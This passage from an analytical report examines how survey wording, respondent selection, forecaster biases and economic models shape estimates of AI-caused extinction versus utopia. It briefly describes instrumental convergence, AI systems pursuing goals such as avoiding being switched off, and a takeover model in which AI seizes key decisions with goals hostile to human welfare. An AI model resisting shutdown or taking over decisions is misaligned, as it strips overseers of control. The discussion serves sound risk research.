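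The ranges could still have raised the figures. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance scores 2.5%, and someone who would have typed 5%, like the median researcher in ESPAI, scores 12.5%. Partition dependence would also pull most people's answers up, because five of the seven ranges lie above 20% and someone who picked a range at random would score 50% on average.

Coarse ranges can distort the comparison even when both extremes use the same ones. ESPAI's medians of 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one both fall in the 5–20% range. Both would be recorded as the midpoint, 12.5%, so the two outcomes would appear equally likely even though the good one was rated twice as likely. Coarse ranges distort small probabilities most, and in most surveys the bad outcome has the smaller probability. Adding ranges such as "under 0.1%" and "0.1–1%" at the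 low end would preserve more of the differences between small probabilities, though offering many low ranges would probably lower people's answers.

The choice between mean and median also affects the comparison. In the five-category question, reporting the mean instead of the median raises the upside by more than the downside. In the question about extinction alone, it raises the downside from 5% to 16.2%, which shifts the comparison towards the downside if the extinction figure comes from that question.

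Some analysts prefer the geometric mean, which for five answers is the fifth root of their product, because it gives a few high answers less influence. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 30%, the ordinary mean is 9% and the geometric mean is 4.6%. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some of the XPT's participants answered zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves the zeros out, which can make the geometric mean rise when someone becomes less worried. If the person who said 1% changes their answer to 0%, the group's geometric mean without zeros rises from 4.6% to 6.8%.

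### Which way each feature pushes

The table lists the likely effects on typical answers, in which the upside is at least 10% and the downside is about 5%.

| Feature | Upside tail | Downside tail | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about one outcome alone | Unknown, probably raises it | Raises the mean but not the median | AI question, though the order and wording also differed |
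| Naming loss of control as the cause | Not applicable | May raise it | AI question |
| Five categories with a pull towards 20% | Raises it if below 20%, lowers it if above | Usually raises it | Other subjects |
| Describing an outcome in more detail | Raises it if the detail is about good outcomes | Raises it if the detail is about bad outcomes | Other subjects |
| "Rapid growth in flourishing" as the good example | Probably raises it | Little or none | No experiment |
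| Counting a future far below the best as a catastrophe | None, unless "good" then means near-best | Raises it | Follows from the definition |
| Rare examples and "1 in X" answers | Unknown, probably small | Lowers it greatly | AI question, members of the public only |
| Wide ranges scored at midpoints | Can raise or lower it | Usually raises very small answers | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Reporting the mean instead of the median | Raises it | Raises it, most of all when asked alone | AI questions |

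Researchers can't simply add these effects together. A survey that describes a vivid bad outcome and a mild good one might inflate the probabilities of both, and researchers haven't measured most of the effects for good outcomes. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general correction, such as halving every published probability of extinction.

### A test that treats both extremes alike

A fairer survey would ask about two similarly precise events. The bad one could be that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, as in the XPT. The good one also needs a threshold, such as AI raising average life expectancy worldwide above 100 while extreme poverty falls below 1% of the population. Both questions would use the same deadline and assumptions about AI progress.

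Organisers would also need to choose good and bad events that are equally extreme. They could ask a separate group to rate how much better or worse each event would make the world, then make the good event more or less ambitious until the two ratings were about the same size. This would probably fail for extinction, since many people think nothing could be as good as extinction is bad. That is a reason to use a less extreme disaster for the test.

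The survey would then assign people at random to different formats. Some would give the probability of one event alone. Others would divide 100% among four categories: the good event only, the bad event only, both, and neither. "Both" is necessary because the survivors of a catastrophe could still become healthy and rich before the deadline. For a third group, the organisers would split either the good or the bad event, chosen at random, into two categories. If partition dependence affects both tails equally and the two events start at similar probabilities, splitting either event should raise its total probability by about the same amount.

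Half the people in every group would answer in percentages and the other half in the form "1 in X". Half of the people using each format would first see a list of examples ranging from very rare to very common events. Everyone would also estimate some probabilities that the organisers can check, such as the risk of dying from a bee sting. Karger favours such questions because the organisers can use them to find out which format makes people more accurate, whereas questions about 2100 will resolve too late to be useful for this. The checkable questions should also cover likely events, since a format that improves estimates near one in a million might not improve estimates near 20%.

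ESPAI's 2023 sample of about 2,700 people would be large enough to test much of this. If the sample were split evenly between two formats, a difference of five or six percentage points in the share answering at least 10% would usually be detectable. If changing the format multiplied the probabilities of utopia and catastrophe by the same factor, the ratio between them would be more reliable than either probability. If it changed only the probability of catastrophe, as the few results so far suggest but don't establish, the ratio wouldn't mean much without a description of how the organisers asked about each outcome.

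## Forecasters' selection, motives and track record

Even a well-worded question can give misleading results if the people who answer it are unrepresentative. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), 85% of the researchers invited did not take part, and their views are unknown. Those who did answer may have had hopes or fears that affected their estimates. Forecasters' accuracy can be checked against their past forecasts, but only for events much nearer than extinction or utopia.

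### The researchers who did not reply

The response figures alone can't rule out a large nonresponse bias. Of those who answered, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among all the researchers invited, the share could be anywhere from about 9%, if every nonrespondent would have answered below 5%, to about 94%, if none would have. Confidence in the survey therefore has to come from evidence about why people did or didn't reply.

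Grace, who leads the survey, thinks the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People could look at three pages of the questionnaire before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics can have quit over the extinction questions. She adds that surveys sent to this many people typically get a response rate of around 10%, which compares well with this survey's 15%, though a normal response rate doesn't show that a sample is representative.

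Her best argument rests on the researchers who said in ESPAI that they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Someone who took the survey out of alarm about AI would be unlikely to say they had barely thought about it, so alarmed volunteers can't be responsible for the 5%.

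The roughly 10% of respondents who said the subject was a particular interest of theirs could still have raised the mean. If they had given extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 30% and everyone else had given 6.6%, the overall mean would be the 9% that ESPAI reported. Removing the group would then lower the mean by more than two percentage points and might leave the median unchanged.

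Some people also refuse the survey because they dislike its premise. In what Grace calls a tiny informal poll, such objections accounted for perhaps a tenth of refusals, though she thinks this estimate is too high. If it is right and all the objectors would have answered 0%, the share of researchers giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. This assumes that the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents.

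Demographic differences are easier to measure. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. A perfectly representative survey might therefore have found slightly more concern than ESPAI did.

### Audiences and experts who know the arguments

Kestin and Soares polled a far less representative group, the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before the talk, the audience's mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times ESPAI's 16.2%, though the different wording and answer ranges may explain part of the gap.

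Another of their questions allows a cleaner comparison because two earlier polls had used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed since those polls, but selection probably explains most of the gap of more than 50 points between the audience and the undergraduates, since both groups were at or near the same university.

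People's estimates also depended on what they had just heard. Before the event, those who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't. Afterwards, the 15 people who had previously heard only a little raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Surveying newcomers straight after a persuasive talk will therefore show more concern than surveying the same people a day earlier.

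Many AI researchers are also unfamiliar with these arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned.

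Unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism, as Field suggests, but it probably explains little of the low median among AI researchers. The correlation in Field's survey could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also invited fellows of an AI safety programme, who knew the vocabulary and were worried, and a few such people can create a correlation in a sample of 111. In ESPAI's much larger sample, people who had thought a lot about the subject were at most slightly more worried than the rest.

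### Whether selection affects the upside

Most discussion of selection is about whether worried people inflate estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The little evidence on good outcomes suggests that people interested in advanced AI give higher probabilities to both. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave above-average probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A survey that attracts such people would exaggerate both probabilities, perhaps without changing the ratio between them much.

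In ESPAI, women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. Their underrepresentation therefore raises the average probabilities of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but only slightly, because women were about a tenth of the people invited. Even if their mean for extremely good outcomes had been ten percentage points below everyone else's, weighting women by their share of the people invited would lower the overall mean by only about a third of a point.

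Career choice could matter more, and it would not show up in a response rate. Kestin and Soares note that people who become AI researchers may be those who see less danger in AI. Presumably they also see more promise in it, since someone who thought AI would achieve nothing of value would probably have studied something else. If so, even a survey of every AI researcher in the world would tend to overstate the upside and understate the downside, compared with a survey of equally knowledgeable people in other jobs. FRI's panel of policy researchers, economists and computer scientists avoids some of this problem, but it has never given a probability of utopia.

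### Hope and fear

People who want AI to go well might persuade themselves that it will, which psychologists call desirability bias, or wishful thinking. This bias is harder to demonstrate than one might expect, as Krizan and Windschitl (2007) explain in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, because people's preferences and expectations can match for other reasons. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But some voters may have come to support the candidate they thought would win, and others may have read news that made one candidate seem both more appealing and more likely to win.

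The same problem affects forecasts about AI. If employees of AI companies are more hopeful than other people, their hopes may have led them to the job, or their knowledge may have both made them hopeful and led them to the job. Only an experiment that makes an outcome more or less desirable without changing the evidence can isolate wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl found the evidence from such experiments "surprisingly thin" and the results mixed.

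They also suggest that the bias should be weaker when people know that events will soon prove them right or wrong, because they then have a reason to restrain their hopes. Forecasters of AI's effects in 2100 have little such reason, so wishful thinking could affect their forecasts more than it affects bets on cards or football. More recent experiments on unpleasant outcomes also suggest wishful thinking. People were worse at recognising patterns that meant something bad was coming, especially when the patterns were hard to tell apart. Evidence about the long-run effects of AI is also extremely ambiguous.

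In a later article, *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl report that people's desires affect the probabilities they give differently from their plain predictions of what will happen. Surveys about AI nearly always ask for probabilities, so experiments in which people predict a win or a loss may not be a good guide to how desires affect the answers.

Fear can have the opposite effect, making bad outcomes seem more likely. Harris, Corner and Hahn showed people a picture representing the chance of an event and asked how likely the event was. People judged a harmful event more likely than a neutral one with the same chance, but only when someone could still do something about it. Related experiments on very good outcomes found no effect.

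Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, attributes effects like this to the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating. An official who underestimates the risk of a flood may be responsible for deaths, while one who overestimates it wastes some sandbags, so it makes sense for the official to state a figure near the top of the plausible range. If each percentage point of underestimation does harm *a* and each point of overestimation does harm *b*, the figure that minimizes expected harm is the one that the true risk has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of falling below.

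This matters most when people are very unsure. A researcher might think the risk of extinction from AI is between 0.1% and 10%, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the median is 1%. If the researcher considers underestimates four times as bad as overestimates, the best figure to state is the one with an 80% chance of being too high, which is about 4%. Multiplying this 4% by the harm of extinction would then count the severity of extinction twice.

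Wishful thinking should make people overestimate the upside and underestimate the downside. The severity effect should make them overestimate the downside without changing their estimate of the upside. Both can occur in the same person, and their effects on the downside estimate may partly cancel out, but nothing in these experiments offsets the effect of wishful thinking on the upside.

No one seems to have published a test of either effect on forecasts about AI. The nearest evidence is Karger and colleagues' finding that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which suggests some bias but doesn't show that fear caused it. Researchers could easily run an experiment by asking two random groups how likely AI is to reach a certain level of ability by 2030, after describing to one group the diseases such AI could cure and to the other the weapons it could help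 build. Any difference between the groups' answers would come from the descriptions.

### What four years of results show

A good record on questions with known answers would be a reason to trust someone's long-run forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) check the first 38 of its 172 questions. Participants underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned in 2022 to results that later occurred.

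| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and together they favour the experts' view of AI by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

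Experts did not have better judgment in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was again larger. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which would explain why they did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on hydrogen.

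Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference in their estimates for 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. These results give no grounds for dismissing either the worried or the unworried participants as bad forecasters.

These results do not show that both views are equally well founded. Participants differed little in accuracy, and many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so a moderate relationship would hardly show up in the results even if there was one. The typical participant also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. Those rules work well for quantities that change slowly, but the no-change rule would give both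 extinction and utopia a probability of zero.

### Forecasts that AI has since overtaken

In 2025, LEAP's experts made a forecast that now looks slow. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven mathematical problems had been solved at the time. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%.

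AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

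The event happened, so the 60% was not a mistake in itself, but it happened surprisingly soon. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years would imply about 9% in the first year and a half. Other forecasts were further off. The AI researchers who answered ESPAI in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a similar achievement, and Todd himself, a LEAP panellist, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

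Todd reviewed about 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too low. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasts by leaders of AI companies were slightly too high.

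Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many of them cover the same burst of progress, so the review is weaker evidence than its length suggests. An important exception in the review is that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Calibration on a million questions

A study published in October 2026 is more favourable to the forecasting platforms. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects. Their main result was that the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time (quoted in Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*).

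Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) describes a market that puts every sports team's chance of winning at 50%. Half the teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't help anyone predict which teams will win.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events involving elections. The result for technology seems to conflict with Todd's review, but both could be right because the subject is broad, and traders could easily expect too many products to launch on time while underestimating how well AI models will do in tests. The overestimates of conflict would fit the severity effect, though they could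 also arise because traders don't bother to bet against unlikely events.

This doesn't show that Metaculus or Manifold is well calibrated about the extremes. The study includes only questions with known answers, over periods of hours to years. Such questions can include incorrect predictions of human extinction but never a correct one, because nobody would be left to record it.

### Why underestimating AI need not mean underestimating the extremes

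Forecasters who underestimated what AI could do have sometimes, but not always, also underestimated the probabilities of both utopian and catastrophic outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that AI will outdo people at everything by 2060. If it does, she sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of an extremely good outcome, and she assumes that neither will happen otherwise. Her overall probabilities are then 2% and 8%. If recent progress persuades her to raise the 40% to 80%, both double, to 4% and 16%, and the good outcome is still four times as likely as the bad one.

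But the same progress could change her view of what powerful AI would do. She might decide that its early arrival leaves too little time for safety research and raise the 5% to 10%, which would make her overall probability of extinction 8%. Or she might note that very capable systems have so far done little harm and lower the 5% to 2%. Her overall probability would then be 1.6%, below where it started, and she would have underestimated AI's abilities and overestimated its danger.

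The argument is even weaker for forecasters who had already assumed that powerful AI would exist. ESPAI asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence when judging the chances of extremely good and bad outcomes, so learning that it will come sooner doesn't by itself make their answers wrong. Superforecasters in the XPT raised their median forecast for extinction by 2100 only to 1% when FRI asked them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. Underestimating AI's progress therefore can't explain most of their disagreement with the worried experts.

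Forecasts of output and employment may be more relevant to the probability of utopia than forecasts of AI's test scores. Longer lives and an end to poverty would require hospitals, regulators and employers to adopt AI, and forecasters have so far been right that adoption would be slow. Some routes to catastrophe, such as an engineered disease, would need much less cooperation. So if AI proves more capable than forecasters expected, that is somewhat better evidence that their probability of catastrophe was too low than that their probability of utopia was, although a single medical breakthrough could also spread fast.

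### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best people do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 FRI announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its standard test. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but Metaculus has similar results. In its summer 2026 comparison, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 comparison were still human, and a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the ten best.

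AI models have some advantages over people in forecasting extinction and utopia. They have no savings to protect, and their incentives don't depend on surviving to collect a prize. Researchers could also ask the same model about both extremes in hundreds of wordings without its earlier answers influencing later ones, which would be impossible with a human panel. But models learn from text that people wrote, including published estimates of AI risk, so their answers may repeat human opinions and biases.

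Their skill may not extend to conditional questions either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that FRI tested this about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The specialists he interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Forecasts of AI progress have also been weak. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

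Decisions about AI require estimates of what slowing progress would cause, which are even harder to make than conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast describes what tends to happen alongside slow progress, which may differ from the effects of slowing it. For example, AI might advance slowly because a war has destroyed chip factories, and the same war could make a global catastrophe more likely. Someone who compared the conditional forecasts for slow and fast progress would then underestimate how much safer a deliberate slowdown might be.

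AI forecasters could in principle separate the two by estimating every combination of ten factors, such as war and recession, and changing only the speed of progress. If each factor has two possible values, that means 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Checking the answers is difficult because researchers cannot rerun history. FRI is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see the effect.

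## How much catastrophe risk a given benefit would justify

Whether to build advanced AI depends not only on the probabilities of both extremes but also on how much people would gain if AI went extremely well and how much they would lose if it killed everyone. Economists have measured the gain and the loss on one scale and calculated the highest risk of extinction that a given benefit would justify. Their answers range from a tiny fraction of 1% to nearly 100%, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much good extra wealth does. When the probabilities come from surveys, changing the question format is enough to change the conclusion from accepting the risk to rejecting it.

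### What growth is worth and what extinction costs

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's total wellbeing, or utility. Using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual US rate, but each year of use carries a small chance of killing everyone. The planner can stop at any time and keep the gains so far.

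To compare the gain with the risk, Jones needs the value of a year of life in terms of consumption. Americans' lives are typically valued at around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as

*δv* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. At the start *v* is 6. If *δ* is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner goes ahead. If *δ* is 2%, the loss is 12% and the planner never starts. Jones made up both risks to show how sharply the decision can change.

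*v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and an extra dollar does less for them. With *δ* at 1%, the planner stops using AI when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which also appears in the interest-rate formula and measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. If *γ* is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The planner then uses AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If *γ* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

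In Jones's other model, which is closer to the choice people usually debate, AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting benefits. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest one-off risk the planner would accept.

| *γ* | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
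| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little utility when *γ* is 2 or 3, because utility then has a ceiling. When *γ* is 2, an average American today has 6 units of utility and the ceiling is 7, so no amount of wealth can add more than one unit.

### Why longer lives justify much more risk

That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. In the last column of the table, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how long people can expect to live.

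Most of the increase in the acceptable risk comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and mortality adds another 1%, or 0.5% with AI. The combined rate therefore falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more even if nobody gets any richer. A planner would accept a 25% chance of losing everything in exchange for that gain.

FRI's median expert expected a much smaller gain from rapid AI progress, with US life expectancy reaching 95 by 2100 instead of 85. Converting those lifespans into constant death rates and putting them into Jones's model gives an acceptable risk of about 6%, counting only the benefit of longer life. Even that figure is too high, because the model assumes death rates fall at once rather than over several decades.

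### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones treats extinction as a single gamble. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four steps. AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people arrives with probability *p*₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability *p*₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the outset with probability *p*₃. If its goals start out good, it fails to correct them as circumstances change with probability *p*₄. The probability of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

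*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Doom can come about in several ways. An AI system might use up resources people need because its goals don't include human welfare. Its goals might define human welfare too narrowly and leave out something essential, such as fresh water, or too broadly and include something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. It might ignore slowly accumulating side effects of economic growth. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

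The best outcome, "cornucopia", also requires an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth of 20% or 30% a year is impossible while slow human decision-makers remain in charge. Some survey respondents might therefore count cornucopia as a catastrophe, as they might Singularia.

Growiec and Prettner illustrate the formula with sets of invented probabilities. Here are three of them, with the chance of cornucopia that each implies.

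| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Doom | Cornucopia | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 70% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 20% |

The chance of doom is between 15% and 20% in every row, but the chance of cornucopia varies tenfold. Someone who knows only a researcher's *p*(doom) can't tell whether that researcher thinks the gamble is a good one.

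Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much extinction risk a planner would accept. In their preferred case, *γ* is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. This planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at that discount rate a loss so distant counts for only 0.28% as much as the same loss today.

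These limits also depend heavily on *γ*. At a *γ* of 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. At 1, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 45%, and at 2, only about one in 87,000.

### Why 0.28% is so low

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% is far below the 4.9% that Jones finds with *γ* at 2, even though their *γ* is lower and their AI brings three times as much growth. Most of the difference comes from how they value life. They measure utility from a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, so subsistence would cost $1 a year for someone who spends $47,000.

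With *γ* at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At the average American's level of consumption, a single year of life is then worth roughly $17 million, more than the $10 million Jones uses for 40 years. If Growiec and Prettner had used Jones's value of six and kept everything else the same, their planner would have accepted a risk of about 16%.

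There are good reasons to treat extinction as worse than the sum of the individual deaths, but the 430 isn't based on any of them, so the 0.28% is weak evidence that ordinary caution about risk rules out nearly every gamble on AI.

### A small model of the choice

A simplified version of Jones's model makes the trade-off easier to see. Present life is worth 6 units of utility and extinction is worth 0. If AI goes well, it multiplies everyone's consumption and adds *G* units. A planner breaks even when the chance of extinction, *d*, satisfies

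(1 − *d*)(6 + *G*) = 6, or *d* = *G* / (6 + *G*)

If AI multiplies consumption by *m*, *G* is ln *m* with logarithmic utility and 1 − 1/*m* when *γ* is 2. Multiplying consumption by 10 therefore adds 2.3 units with logarithmic utility, which justifies a risk of 2.3/8.3, or 27.7%. When *γ* is 2, it adds 0.9 units and justifies a risk of 13%.

| Consumption multiplied by | Highest risk, logarithmic utility | Highest risk, *γ* = 2 |
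|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| 20 | 33.3% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 14.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 69.7% | 14.3% |

When *γ* is 2, these limits are higher than Jones's because the small model assumes that consumption would stay at today's level without AI. In Jones's model, people get richer even without AI, so AI adds less.

### What the survey answers imply

The break-even formula assumes that AI either succeeds or kills everyone, but most survey respondents also give a lot of probability to outcomes in between. The simplest way to include their answers is to assume that all the middle categories leave life as it is now. Suppose an extremely good outcome multiplies consumption by 20, which adds 3.0 units with logarithmic utility, and an extremely bad one costs all 6. If *q* is the upside tail and *d* the downside tail, the planner should accept the gamble when

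*q* × 3.0 > *d* × 6

The extremely good outcome has to be more than twice as likely as the extremely bad one. The table applies this rule to answers from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues and its 2023 successor.

| Survey answers | *q* | *d* | Expected gain | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 medians | 20% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Accept |
| 2023 medians | 10% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Break even |
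| 2023 means | 23% | 9% | 0.69 | 0.54 | Accept |
| 2023 means, with the direct extinction question | 23% | 16.2% | 0.69 | 0.97 | Reject |

The last two rows use answers from the same survey, so changing how the organisers asked about extremely bad outcomes is enough to reverse the conclusion.

The last row also compares a downside that the organisers asked about directly with an upside that they didn't. If a direct question raised the upside by the same factor, to about 41%, the expected gain would be 1.23 and the planner would accept again. A policy argument that combines the two published figures therefore depends partly on which outcome the organisers asked about directly.

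Even if the format stays the same, the verdicts are sensitive to the assumed factor of 20. The survey describes the good extreme as "rapid growth in human flourishing" and doesn't mention consumption, so this factor doesn't come from the survey. It is roughly how much richer people would be after a century of 5% growth than after a century of 2% growth. With a factor of 10, the verdict based on the 2023 means would narrowly be to reject, with a gain of 0.53 and a loss of 0.54.

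Ignoring the middle categories matters less. Suppose an "on balance good" outcome doubles consumption and an "on balance bad" one halves it. This adds about 0.07 or 0.08 units to the 2023 rows, enough to make the result "accept" for the medians but not to change the result in the last row. The direct question's inclusion of severe disempowerment might matter more. Anyone who thinks people could live fairly well under AI rule would count that part of the 16.2% as a loss of less than 6 units.

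### Whether the benefits have a ceiling

The choice of *γ* can outweigh all these differences between surveys. With *γ* at 2, multiplying consumption by 20 adds only 0.95 units, so the good outcome has to be more than six times as likely as the bad one, and the result in every row of the table is "reject". With *γ* at 0.5, it adds 6.9 units, and the result in every row is "accept".

Neither value is absurd. Growiec and Prettner cite studies of individual behaviour that mostly put *γ* above 1, whereas the comparison of bond yields across countries suggested a value closer to 0.5. Unlike those studies, bond yields reflect how willing people are to accept uneven consumption over time, while the planner needs to know how willing they are to gamble. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model uses one number for both attitudes, and that neither need match how people feel about extinction.

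Jones has another reason to prefer a *γ* above 1. If *γ* is 1 or less, a planner offered infinite consumption would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. This is a good objection to using logarithmic utility for unlimited wealth, but a weaker objection to using it for a 20-fold increase. Utility could rise with the logarithm of consumption over a wide range and then level off, and nobody has the data on people 20 times as rich as the average American that would show where it levels off.

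A ceiling on the value of consumption also does not limit the value of other benefits. If the extremely good outcome doubles people's lifespans and multiplies their consumption by 20, the total rises from 6 units to 18 with logarithmic utility and to 13.9 with *γ* at 2. In both cases, accepting the risk is then the better choice in every row of the table. Whether respondents had much longer lives in mind when they read "human flourishing" may therefore matter more than the question format.

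However, FRI's panel expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat even with rapid AI progress. Someone who measures the benefit by life satisfaction, rather than by what people would pay for it, would see very little benefit to justify a risk of catastrophe.

### Counting people who are not yet born

In Jones's simpler model, counting future generations doesn't change how much extinction risk is acceptable. Future people would lose their lives if AI caused extinction and would be richer if it went well, so including them multiplies the gain and the loss by the same amount.

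The acceptable risk is lower if people would have become rich without advanced AI. At 2% a year, consumption grows 20-fold in about 150 years. People born after that would gain little from having AI earlier, especially if utility has a ceiling, but they would lose everything in an extinction. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the risk falls to zero as the discount rate does.

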